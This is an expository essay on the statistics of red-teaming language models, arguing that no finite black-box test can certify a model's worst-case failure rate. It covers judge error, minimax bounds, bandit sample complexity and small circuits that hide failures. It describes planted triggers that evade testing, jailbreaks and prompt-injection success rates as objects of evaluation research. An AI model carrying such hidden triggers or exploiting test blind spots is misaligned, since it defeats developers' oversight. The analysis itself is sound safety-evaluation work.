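# Estimating a model's worst-case failure rate over all prompts: what finite red-teaming can and cannot certify

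## What a red team estimates and what it observes

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. A large language model is a program that reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. To test one, the red team writes prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, such as abuse of the user or instructions for making a poison. The attackers may be people, language models, or both. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results as part of the case for releasing it.

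A red team can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model accepts. How much can the team learn from the results about the prompts it did not try, especially the one on which the model is most likely to fail? That worst prompt matters because attackers search for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random, and whoever finds one can share it.

Two papers from 2022 show early red-teaming of language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attacks. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier, a smaller model that recognises offensive text, marked the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers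 make 38,961 attacks and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Both groups wanted failures that they could study and fix. Perez and colleagues said that a test that finds no failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested, and they warned against treating their method as an exhaustive search.

### The judge and the coin

The judge takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 if the answer counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. It may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, or another language model with grading instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, which is roughly what an expert would decide after carefully applying the developer's policy.

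What a red team observes can differ widely from what it is trying to estimate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two models under the same attack. A human annotator counted failures in 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

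Judge errors matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is r, and the judge catches a share t of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, then the rate it reports will average tr + f(1 − r), as Chouldechova and colleagues show. If r is one in a million and f is one in a thousand, the judge raises about a thousand false alarms for each real failure. A low t has the opposite effect, lowering the reported rate because the judge misses real failures. Every probability below is therefore relative to a fixed judge, and a stricter or more lenient one would change all the numbers even if the model stayed the same.

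Even with a perfect judge, one answer says little about one prompt. Language models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. Write p(x) for the failure probability of prompt x: the chance that one sampled answer to x is a failure in the eyes of the judge. A query is one prompt sent and one answer judged. It amounts to one toss of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability p(x), and the tester sees how the coin fell without seeing its bias. (If the developer removes the randomness, p(x) is simply 0 or 1.)

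Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability. They found that many prompts have small but non-zero values, below 0.01. These include jailbreaks (prompts that aim to get round a model's safeguards) that look ineffective because most samples end in a refusal. If a prompt has p(x) = 0.01, a single query produces no failure 99 times in 100, but 392 queries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, one with 392 sampled answers per request and the other with one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31% respectively, and part of that gap may come from the extra samples. Ganguli and colleagues used the same effect deliberately by showing the attacker two answers at every turn, which doubled the chances of catching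 a bad one.

A tester with n queries thus has to divide them between trying more prompts and trying the same prompts more often.

### How many prompts there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and prompts are exactly 20 tokens long, about the length of a sentence, there are 100,000 choices at each position. The number of possible prompts, N, is therefore (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰. A tester who had sent a billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

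Most of these strings are gibberish, but they can't all be ignored, because some effective jailbreaks contain gibberish. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and a service answering a billion queries a day would need about 270 million years to get through them. Each additional token multiplies the count. With gibberish included, a prompt of 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, has 10^1,000,000 possible forms.

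The number of possible prompts, N, is finite if prompt length is limited and infinite otherwise. Even when N is finite, the space is unbounded in practice, because any number of prompts n that a red team could feasibly test is a negligible fraction of N. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, as Jones and colleagues note, while models in use process billions of queries daily. The users of a popular model therefore submit far more prompts than its developer tested, but they still cover very little of the space.

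### One prompt, the average and the worst case

Safety reports often conflate three quantities that can differ by many orders of magnitude. The first is p(x), the probability that the model fails on a single prompt x. The second is the average failure rate, μ, which is the mean of p(x) over prompts drawn from a distribution D. The third is the worst-case failure probability, p\*, which is the supremum of p(x) over all allowed prompts, meaning the smallest number that p(x) never exceeds. μ and p\* are meaningful only if someone specifies D and the set of allowed prompts.

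An example shows how far apart μ and p\* can be. Suppose the allowed prompts are the 10¹⁰⁰ strings above and D makes each equally likely. The first model never fails unless the prompt opens with one particular sequence of four tokens, in which case it always fails. Such a sequence is a trigger, an input feature that switches a model from safe to unsafe behaviour. The probability that a random prompt opens with it is 1/(10⁵)⁴ = 10⁻²⁰, so μ = 10⁻²⁰, while p\* = 1. A second model fails with probability one in a thousand on every prompt, so μ = p\* = 10⁻³. A third model never fails, so μ = p\* = 0.

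| Model | μ | p\* | Chance that 1,000 random queries find no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails only on the trigger | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | almost exactly 1 |
| Fails one time in 1,000 on every prompt | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Never fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model with the trigger has a far lower average failure rate than the one with a small flaw everywhere, but its worst-case failure rate is as high as it can be. Although 10⁸⁰ prompts make it fail, a billion random queries would have only one chance in a hundred billion of hitting any of them. Someone who knows the four trigger tokens can make the model fail with one query.

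Published figures are mostly averages. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reported that 98.76% of responses to requests that break its usage policy were harmless, plus or minus 0.29 points. That gives an estimate of μ of about 1.2% under one particular D, a set of English-language requests that Anthropic had assembled. The margin of error applies only to that D. A 2026 Anthropic system card reports both the result of a search for the worst case and a finding about an average, and neither can substitute for the other. The search found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. The finding about an average was that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models had.

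The average also changes with D, even when the model stays fixed. When Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the chatbot's rate of such replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on one pattern that worked.

An average success rate can also hide wide variation between targets. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower observed rate suggests that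 the attack worked easily on some targets and hardly ever on others. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts.

The rare prompts with the highest failure probabilities form the tail of the distribution of p(x), with p\* at the far end. Jones and colleagues use a related quantity, the "worst-query risk": the largest p(x) among n prompts drawn from D. This risk tends to grow with n and cannot exceed p\*, but it may stay far below p\*. In the trigger example, the worst-query risk of a billion random prompts is almost certainly zero.

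### What it would mean to certify

An estimator is a rule that turns the record of a test, the prompts and the verdicts on the answers, into a number. To say how good the best possible rule is, statisticians use the minimax risk. For each estimator, find the model in a stated class on which its expected error is largest; then pick the estimator for which this largest error is smallest. In symbols, with F for the class of models and p̂ for the estimate:

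minimax risk = inf over estimators p̂ of sup over models f in F of E|p̂ − p\*(f)|

Since p\* lies between 0 and 1, a tester who sends no queries and always answers ½ is never wrong by more than ½. A minimax risk close to ½ would therefore mean that, in the worst case, the queries barely improve on this guess.

To certify a model is to give an upper bound on p\* that holds with stated confidence for every model in a stated class. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) similarly requires an evaluation's estimate to fall within a set error, with a set probability, for every model in the class. The confidence refers to the random draws made during the test, including which prompts were selected, and not to the probability that this particular model is safe. The bound p\* ≤ 1 always holds, so only a bound below 1 is informative. A structural assumption, which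 links behaviour on untested prompts to behaviour on tested ones, makes certification easier by shrinking the class, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the assumption.

The results also depend on what the tester can see and do. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes three kinds of tester. A passive tester draws prompts independently from a fixed distribution, as Perez and colleagues did with their first half million questions. An adaptive tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers, as a crowdworker does in conversation. Both have black-box access, meaning they see only the model's answers. A white-box tester also sees the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the internal activations the model computes as it reads a prompt.

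Adaptive testing makes n, the number of independent trials, harder to count. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last, has run one trial of a campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Using n = 100 in a formula for independent draws would therefore overstate the evidence.

### A found failure and a clean result

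Suppose a red-teamer finds a prompt x that yields a harmful answer, then sends it ten more times and gets a harmful answer each time. If p(x) were below 0.74, ten failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so she can state with 95% confidence that p(x) is at least 0.74. Since p\* is at least as large as p(x) for every allowed prompt, the same bound holds for p\*, however many other prompts there are. She needs the fresh repeats because she chose the prompt for its first failure, which alone proves only that p(x) is above zero. She also needs the judge to be right, but with only one prompt to check, she can read the answers herself.

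Now suppose that she sends a million different prompts and sees no failure. A model that never fails would produce this record, and the model with the four-token trigger almost certainly would too. Wu and colleagues make the general point that for any finite record, there is another model that behaves identically on the tested prompts and differs arbitrarily on the rest. A reproduced failure therefore gives a lower bound on p\*, but a clean result gives no upper bound below 1 unless the tester makes further assumptions. The impossibility proofs derive exact bounds from this observation.

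Software engineers have long faced the same problem. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra calculated that testing one hardware multiplier for 27-bit integers on every input would take more than 10,000 years, and concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". He proposed looking at the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

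Current practice reflects this asymmetry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but that red teams sometimes miss them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a bypass of the model's safeguards that outside researchers had found within days of release. It could say only that nobody had so far discovered a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

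Clean results can still be informative about average failure rates, because the asymmetry concerns only p\*. Kaur asked how far a test of 520 independent prompts would shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a kind of harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate. When the higher rate is 1%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which makes it stronger evidence than a single failure would be. When the higher rate is one in 100,000, a clean result barely moves the odds, while a single failure almost doubles them in favour of the higher rate. A clean result also yields a confidence bound on μ, but only for the distribution that the tester sampled. As Kaur notes, the bound puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption that links the two distributions.

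Researchers have responded in different ways to the lack of an upper bound on p\*. Some accept that no finite black-box test can bound p\* from above without assumptions about the model. Others assume that similar prompts have similar failure probabilities, so that each test also covers nearby untested prompts. A more modest approach is to certify μ instead of p\*, under a distribution that the tester states in advance. Others forecast rare failures by extrapolating the tail of p(x) from the highest values measured in a sample. Some propose going beyond black-box testing, either by inspecting the model's internals or by constraining the model so that certain failures cannot happen.

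## The case that no finite black-box test can bound the worst case

The first of these positions, that black-box testing without assumptions can't bound p\* from above, is also the most pessimistic. Its core is a short counting argument that compares a model that never fails with many models that each fail on a single prompt. The argument relies on the fact that a tester could rarely tell them apart.

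### One hidden prompt

The allowed prompts are numbered from 1 to N. Suppose for now that a model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. Model 0 never fails, and for each j from 1 to N, model j fails only on prompt j. So p\* is 0 for model 0 and 1 for each of the other N models.

Suppose a tester has n queries and follows fixed rules, in which the answers so far determine her next prompt and the complete record determines her estimate of p\*. The rules can be as complex and adaptive as she likes. On model 0 every answer is harmless, so the rules lead her through a particular list of at most n prompts to an estimate, a. If she instead tests model j, where j is not on that list, her first prompt and its answer are the same as before, so her second prompt is also the same, and so on through the last query. She finishes with the same record and gives the same estimate.

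That estimate is wrong by a on model 0 and by 1 − a on model j. The two errors add up to 1, so making one smaller makes the other larger. To turn this into a bound, pick the model at random: half the time model 0, and otherwise one of the N faulty models, all equally likely. The tester's list misses the faulty prompt with probability at least 1 − n/N. Her expected error is therefore at least

½·a + ½·(1 − n/N)·(1 − a) ≥ ½·(1 − n/N)·(a + 1 − a) = ½·(1 − n/N).

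The bound is 0.45 with 10,000 possible prompts and 1,000 queries. With the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts and a billion queries, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁹² below ½.

The bound is nearly as high as it could be. Suppose a tester draws n different prompts at random and estimates the worst-case failure rate as 1 if she sees a failure and (N − n)/(2N − n) otherwise. Her expected error is at most (N − n)/(2N − n) on every deterministic model. After she tests half the prompts, her expected error can still be as large as 1/3, while the simple bound gives 1/4. Picking the faulty models somewhat more than half the time in the argument above raises the bound to match her error, so no tester can guarantee a smaller expected error.

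If prompts can have any length, N is infinite. The same argument then applies to any finite set of prompts chosen as hiding places, and queries outside that set are wasted. Since the set can be arbitrarily large, no tester can get her worst-case expected error below ½. Always guessing ½ achieves that error, so the minimax risk is exactly ½, and queries do not improve it. Statisticians who work on black-box testing take this limit for granted. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021), which concerns whether a learning algorithm's predictions change much when one training example is missing, excludes by definition any test that has to evaluate a supremum over infinitely many inputs.

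The failing region can contain more than one prompt. The model described earlier fails whenever a prompt opens with one particular sequence of four tokens. There are 10²⁰ possible four-token sequences, and each query tests only one of them. The argument therefore holds with 10²⁰ in place of N, even though each faulty model now fails on 10⁸⁰ prompts. A tester with a billion queries still has a worst-case expected error within 10⁻¹¹ of one half.

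### Randomised and adaptive testers

So far the tester has followed fixed rules and the model has been random. The minimax risk is instead defined for a tester who may randomize and who then faces the model that is worst for her strategy. Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, connects the two settings.

A randomised tester can toss all her coins before she starts. After that she is following fixed rules, so her error, averaged over the random choice of model, is at least ½(1 − n/N). This is true for every outcome of the tosses, so it is also true of her average over them. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so there is at least one model on which her expected error is ½(1 − n/N) or more.

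The general principle is that, for any random mixture of models, the lowest error a fixed testing rule can achieve is a lower bound on the worst-case error of every randomised tester. To prove an impossibility, it is therefore enough to find one mixture on which every fixed rule has high error, without examining every possible testing strategy. Srivastava uses this principle to bound the error of adaptive testers when a model's behaviour depends on a hidden context.

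Adapting prompts to earlier answers does little to help a red-teamer bound the worst case. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, studied search procedures that choose each trial based on earlier ones, such as simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. They describe such a procedure as a decision tree in which each node is a query with a branch for every possible answer. An adaptive tester gains over a passive one by taking different branches on different models. But as long as every answer is harmless, she follows the same path, and adapting gives her no advantage.

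Droste and colleagues analysed the pure version of this problem, a "needle in a haystack" function that is 1 at a single unknown point and 0 at the other N − 1. The best randomised search takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average to find that point, and trying the points in random order without repeats does equally well. Blind sampling that may repeat points takes N queries on average. Remembering which prompts one has tried therefore roughly halves the expected number of queries, and no other strategy can reduce it further.

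Attackers can often learn more than whether an answer failed. A judge can grade answers by how close they come to being harmful, and an automated attack can use the grades to search for a failure. The grades help only if they lead towards the failure, and a tester who relies on this is assuming something about the model. In a problem known as the trap, the score of a string of bits is the number of ones in it, except for one hidden string whose score is twice its length. A search that follows the score moves towards the string of all ones, which is usually far from the hidden one. Droste and colleagues found that the best possible search for the hidden string is exactly as slow as in the haystack problem. They also observe that people who use such heuristics stop them without knowing whether the best point found is the best there is.

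### The empty certificate

A test with a large expected error might still be useful, because a safety team may not need an accurate estimate of p\* if it has a valid upper bound. Suppose a test yields a number U that is at least p\* with probability 95% on every model in the class. What will U be on a model that never fails?

On model j, p\* is 1, so any U below 1 is false, even 0.999. The test can therefore give U below 1 on model j at most 5% of the time. Now consider the runs on model 0 in which U comes out below 1 and the tester never sends prompt j. Each of these runs would have gone exactly the same way on model j, so together they too have a probability of at most 5%. This holds for every j. Since each run leaves at least N − n of the N prompts untried, averaging over j gives

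P(U < 1 on model 0) × (1 − n/N) ≤ 0.05.

When n is a negligible fraction of N, a certificate with 95% confidence gives a perfect model a bound below 1 in at most 5% of runs. In all other runs, the bound is p\* ≤ 1, which is true of every model. The same holds at any confidence level. If there are infinitely many possible prompts, a certificate valid for every model must give a perfect model a bound of 1 with probability at least equal to its confidence level.

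The tester would have to try 90% of all possible prompts to have even a 50% chance of certifying a perfect model. Trying that many is infeasible even when prompts are short.

In the unlimited case, someone who never looks at the model can do as well as a finite red team. She rolls a twenty-sided die and certifies that p\* = 0 if it shows 20, and that p\* ≤ 1 otherwise. Her statement is true at least 95% of the time on every model, so it is a valid 95% certificate, and she certifies that a perfect model has p\* = 0 5% of the time. No finite red team can do so more often without making some assumption.

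A similar problem arises in classical statistics. The Bahadur–Savage theorem shows that, without further assumptions, no method can give a finite-length confidence interval for the mean of a quantity that can take arbitrarily large positive or negative values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to explain why some confidence intervals must be infinitely long. The reason is much the same as for language models, because a tiny probability of an enormous value can change the mean by any amount, and a sample will usually miss that value. The theorem does not apply to the average failure rate μ, because each verdict is 0 or 1 and a rare prompt can shift the average only in proportion to its probability, whereas the worst-case probability p\* gives a rare prompt as much weight as a common one.

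When a tester can assume nothing, simple tests are often about as good as any. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* proves that an elementary test, which splits the data and counts how often the algorithm is unstable, is essentially the best available. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) shows similarly that a naive test has nearly the highest possible chance of detecting that a learning algorithm performs well. It also shows that assuming the algorithm is stable does not remove the difficulty of testing performance, so even a plausible-sounding assumption may not help the tester.

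The asymmetry between a found failure and a clean result is part of a more general theory. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) sorts requirements on a system by whether black-box tests can show, in finite time, that the system violates them or that it satisfies them.

### When the answers are random

Testing is harder when the model's answers are random, because a query to the worst prompt may produce a harmless answer by chance. How much harder depends on how often the other prompts fail.

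In the first case, the other prompts never fail. Model 0 is as before, while model j now fails on prompt j with probability ε. On model 0, the tester again follows a single path, sending prompt j nⱼ times. On model j, she leaves that path only if one of those nⱼ answers is a failure, which has probability at most ε·nⱼ. The nⱼ sum to at most n, so for a random j this probability is at most εn/N. The earlier argument then gives an expected error of at least (ε/2)(1 − εn/N), compared with ε/2 for guessing ε/2 without sending any queries. The queries therefore make little difference until n is of order N/ε. A number of that order is also enough, because sending each prompt about 3/ε times gives a 95% chance of catching the faulty one. If ε is 0.01, that means about 300 queries per prompt.

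The general case is covered by the established theory of multi-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown chances of paying out, and uses past results to decide which to play next. Here, a prompt is an arm and a failure is a payout. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) analyzes how many plays it takes to decide whether the lowest payout rate is above or below a threshold. Swapping failures and successes turns this result into one about the highest failure rate, p\*.

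Their bound uses a measure of how strongly, on average, one answer from a prompt with failure probability q counts against the hypothesis that the probability is really γ:

d(q, γ) = q·ln(q/γ) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − γ)).

Suppose every prompt's failure probability is below the threshold γ, and the tester wants to be wrong at most 5% of the time whichever side of γ the true p\* is on. Then she needs, on average, at least 2.65/d(q, γ) queries on each prompt, and the total is the sum over all N prompts. The table gives this minimum when all the prompts share one failure probability and γ is 0.01 higher.

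| Failure probability of every prompt | Threshold to rule out | Minimum average queries per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 0.01 | 264 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 2,830 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 13,250 |

If prompts hardly ever fail, a single failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, but if they fail half the time, the tester has to detect a small shift in a noisy average. After m queries to a prompt with p(x) = ½, the observed failure rate typically differs from the true one by 0.5/√m, so detecting a shift of ε takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². A tester with an imperfect judge should expect the middle rows. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, even a harmless prompt has a failure probability of 0.05 under that judge, and ruling out an extra percentage point takes about ten times as many queries as with a perfect judge.

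When p\* is above the threshold, the bound is 2.65/d(p\*, γ), with no sum over prompts, because a tester who happened to know the worst prompt could send only that one. If that prompt fails half the time and the threshold is 0.01, the bound is less than two queries. But the tester doesn't know the worst prompt, and Kaufmann and colleagues also prove that any test that treats all prompts alike has to query every one of them even in this case. Their method, Murphy Sampling, performs as well as possible on both sides of the threshold as the permitted error probability shrinks to zero. It is named after Murphy's law because it always assumes that some prompt's failure rate is above the threshold and queries the prompt that looks most likely to be the one. On a safe model, it still has to query all N prompts.

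### The case where every prompt fails half the time

The last row of the table corresponds to a claim by Wu and colleagues, whose argument for it needs correcting. They consider N prompts (which they call environments, each containing one item) and toss a fair coin for each. Depending on the coin, the prompt fails with probability ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. To estimate all N probabilities to within ε, a tester has to determine how each coin landed, which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per prompt, so the total is of order N/ε². The argument is sound up to this point, but they then say that the same construction gives the same bound for estimating only the highest of the N probabilities.

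This construction doesn't prove the remark, because its highest probability is almost certainly ½ + 2ε. The only exception is when all N coins give the lower probability, and with 100 prompts the chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰. Someone who sends no queries and answers ½ + 2ε will almost certainly be right. The remark is still true, and the family with one hidden prompt proves it.

Let model 0 fail with probability ½ on every prompt, and let model j be the same except that prompt j fails with probability ½ + ε. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) contains a full proof about such a family, as a step towards results on another subject. The theorem there concerns identifying the best arm: on some member of the family, any method names the wrong arm with probability at least 1/3 unless it makes about N/(72ε²) plays. Naming the best arm is not the same as estimating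 its rate, which for every faulty model in the family is ½ + ε. But the proof goes by way of a comparison with model 0, and this comparison is just what an estimate of p\* requires. It has four steps:

1. Only queries to prompt j can help to tell model j from model 0. Each of them supplies an amount of evidence, measured by d(½, ½ + ε), that is at most 4ε² when ε is below 0.35.
2. Let nⱼ be the average number of times the tester sends prompt j on model 0. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome of the test differs between the two models by at most the square root of half the total evidence, which is ε√(2nⱼ).
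3. The nⱼ add up to n. Averaged over all j, the difference is therefore at most ε√(2n/N).
4. Suppose the tester could estimate p\* to within less than ε/2 with probability 2/3 on every model. Her estimate would then exceed ½ + ε/2 with probability at most 1/3 on model 0 and at least 2/3 on each model j, a difference of at least 1/3. So ε√(2n/N) must be at least 1/3, which means that n is at least N/(18ε²).

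With just 1,000 prompts and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 556,000 queries.

The bandit literature also has a sharper form of this bound. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) gives a lower bound on the number of plays needed to find an arm within ε of the best, with error probability δ. When all N arms pay out half the time, the bound is roughly N/(2ε²) × ln(1/(2.4δ)). *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* (Hassidim, 2020) describes a method whose number of plays approaches N/(2ε²) × ln(1/δ) as N grows. A tester who has found a near-worst prompt this way can then measure its failure probability by sending it repeatedly, with relatively few extra queries. So N/ε² is the right order for p\* in this case.

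The highest observed failure rate tends to overstate the highest true rate among the prompts tested. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a failure probability of ½ and the tester sends each one 100 times. The highest observed rate will be about 0.66 by luck alone. The same problem arises in reverse when estimating a minimum, for which Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier point out that no unbiased estimator exists. The tester can correct for luck, but each correction reduces one kind of error and increases another. With very many prompts and few repeats, she can overstate the worst failure rate among the prompts she tried while knowing nothing about the prompts she didn't try.

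### Small circuits that hide many failures

The proofs so far allow any model, including models too complicated to build. Wu and colleagues proved that the impossibility still holds for a standard class of simple machines.

The machines are Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits (zeros and ones) and computes AND, OR or NOT, and its size is the number of gates. The input is a string of L bits, so N = 2ᴸ, and an output of 1 counts as a failure. Text fits this description well enough, since a prompt of 20 tokens takes about 340 bits to write down. The tester's task is to estimate how many of the N inputs fail, and she may be wrong by up to M in either direction. According to the theorem, if n queries satisfy

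n × (2M + 1) ≤ N/4,

then no tester, adaptive or randomised, can do this with probability at least 2/3 on every circuit whose size is above some fixed multiple of L. It holds for all sufficiently large L.

The proof reuses the idea of the hidden prompt, with a block of prompts instead of one. Read as binary numbers, the inputs run from 0 to N − 1. If a coin toss comes up heads, the circuit never fails; if it comes up tails, the circuit fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. The number of failures is therefore either 0 or 2M + 1, and no single estimate is within M of both.

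On the circuit that never fails, a tester with fixed rules checks a fixed list of at most n inputs. A random block covers any given input with probability at most about (2M + 1)/N, so it touches her list with probability at most about n(2M + 1)/N, which the condition keeps to at most one quarter. At least three quarters of the time, she would therefore see no failures whether the coin came up heads or tails. She gives the same estimate in both cases and is wrong in at least one of them. Her overall chance of being wrong is at least ¾ × ½ = 3/8, which is more than the allowed one third. Yao's principle extends this bound to testers who make random choices.

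The remaining step is to build a circuit that checks whether the input x lies between the block's first and last numbers, inclusive. Comparing x with a fixed number a takes one gate per bit. The circuit starts at the last bit with the provisional answer "yes, x is at least a" and works towards the first. At each position, it combines the bit of x with the answer so far, using OR if a has a 0 there and AND if a has a 1. The other comparison works the same way with the bits of both numbers flipped, using NOT gates to flip those of x. A final AND joins the two results.

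There are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs. Suppose the tester's count of failing inputs may be off by as much as a million, so that the faulty block has 2,000,001 inputs. The circuit that defeats her has about 300 gates. The theorem's condition holds for every number of queries n up to 2⁹⁸/2,000,001, or about 1.6 × 10²³. At a billion queries a second, exceeding that number would take her about five million years.

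The result is surprising because such a circuit can be described completely in only about 6,000 bits. If she could ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the block lies in the lower half of the range, she could locate it with about a hundred questions. But a black-box query tests only a single input, and because the answer is almost certain to be "no failure", it gives her almost no information. She would spend nearly all her queries on hitting the block for the first time, since a few dozen more are enough to find both its ends.

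Wu and colleagues state their theorem for the number of failing inputs, but it also applies to estimating p\*, because the same two kinds of circuit have p\* = 0 and p\* = 1. A circuit that fails on one exact input is even smaller, with at most about two gates per bit. The bound of ½(1 − n/N) therefore holds even for circuits of that size and does not need the unlimited class assumed at the start of this section.

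### Are these models contrived?

A sceptic will reply that nobody trains a language model to fail on a random block of binary numbers. Training on text makes a model give related answers to related prompts. We may therefore learn little about models built to be useful from a theorem about models designed to evade testing.

The sceptic's objection has some force, but she has to say which models she wants to exclude, and insisting on simple models won't exclude the hidden failures. The size of the hiding circuit grows only in proportion to the length of the input, and 300 gates is tiny compared with a language model with billions of weights. In an artificial neural network, one extra neuron can recognise a hidden input. It has a weight of +1 for each bit that should be 1 and −1 for each bit that should be 0, and it fires only when the total reaches the number of ones in the target. Any size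 limit that allows a useful model will also allow the same model with such a neuron attached. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks and to transformers, the design behind current language models, but they prove it only for circuits.

To rule out hidden failures, a tester needs a condition that links prompts, so that a model can't fail on one without also failing on others the tester is likely to try. Smoothness is one such condition. Another is membership of the class of parity functions, in which any faulty function fails on half of all inputs. The sceptic may well be right that training imposes such a link, but her case then depends on a claim about training that a clean black-box result can't support, because models with hidden failures would have produced the same result. She also can't assume that every failure is an accident of training, since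 people can plant triggers on purpose.

The theorems don't show that any actual model has a hidden failure. The class includes Model 0, which never fails, but its developer can't prove that with any feasible test. The theorems also don't apply to failures that are common under the distribution the tester samples. If one prompt in 10,000 fails every time, 30,000 random queries have a 95% chance of finding a failure. Finally, the theorems assume that the tester sees only the model's answers. Someone who could read the 300-gate circuit would find the ends of the block wired into it, unless its designer had used cryptography to disguise them.

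A tester may also reasonably care only about the model in front of her, not the worst model in a class, and think a hidden failure unlikely. Suppose she believes there is a 99% chance that the model never fails and a 1% chance that it fails on exactly one prompt, equally likely to be any of N = 10²⁰. She then tests n = 10¹² different prompts and finds no failures. This multiplies the odds of a hidden failure by 1 − n/N, a reduction of one part in a hundred million, so her estimate stays at almost exactly 1%. If 1% was a sensible estimate, she had grounds for it before she began testing.

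## The case from similarity between prompts

Many people who rely on testing would reject the hidden-prompt argument's premise that a clean answer to one prompt implies nothing about any other. If a model refuses to explain how to forge a cheque, it will presumably refuse the same request in slightly different words. If similar prompts have similar failure probabilities, each test provides evidence about all the prompts near it, and enough tests can cover every prompt. Safety benchmarks often rely on this assumption without stating it when they test each harmful request in one wording and treat the result as representative of other wordings.

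*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) gives an example of the same reasoning from nuclear engineering, where higher values of a function mean greater hazard. A safety authority may want a guaranteed bound on the function's highest value, and a finite number of evaluations can supply one if the function changes gradually with its inputs. If a language model's p changed gradually from prompt to prompt, a finite number of evaluations could also certify p\*. The number needed would depend on how gradually p changes and on how many independent ways prompts can differ.

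### A grid that covers every prompt

Suppose that d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, so that every prompt is a point in the cube [0,1]^d. Search engines and similar software do something like this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Some small embedding models use 384 numbers. Let the distance between two prompts be the largest difference in any one coordinate, and assume that p is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that

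|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y).

Suppose also that the tester follows fixed rules and that each test gives her the exact value of p(x). She cuts each side of the cube into k equal parts, making k^d cells, and tests the prompt at the centre of each. No prompt is further than 1/(2k) from the centre of its cell, so if v is the highest value she finds, p\* lies between v and v + L/(2k). The upper end is a valid certificate for every model that satisfies the assumption, and the midpoint, v + L/(4k), is wrong by at most L/(4k).

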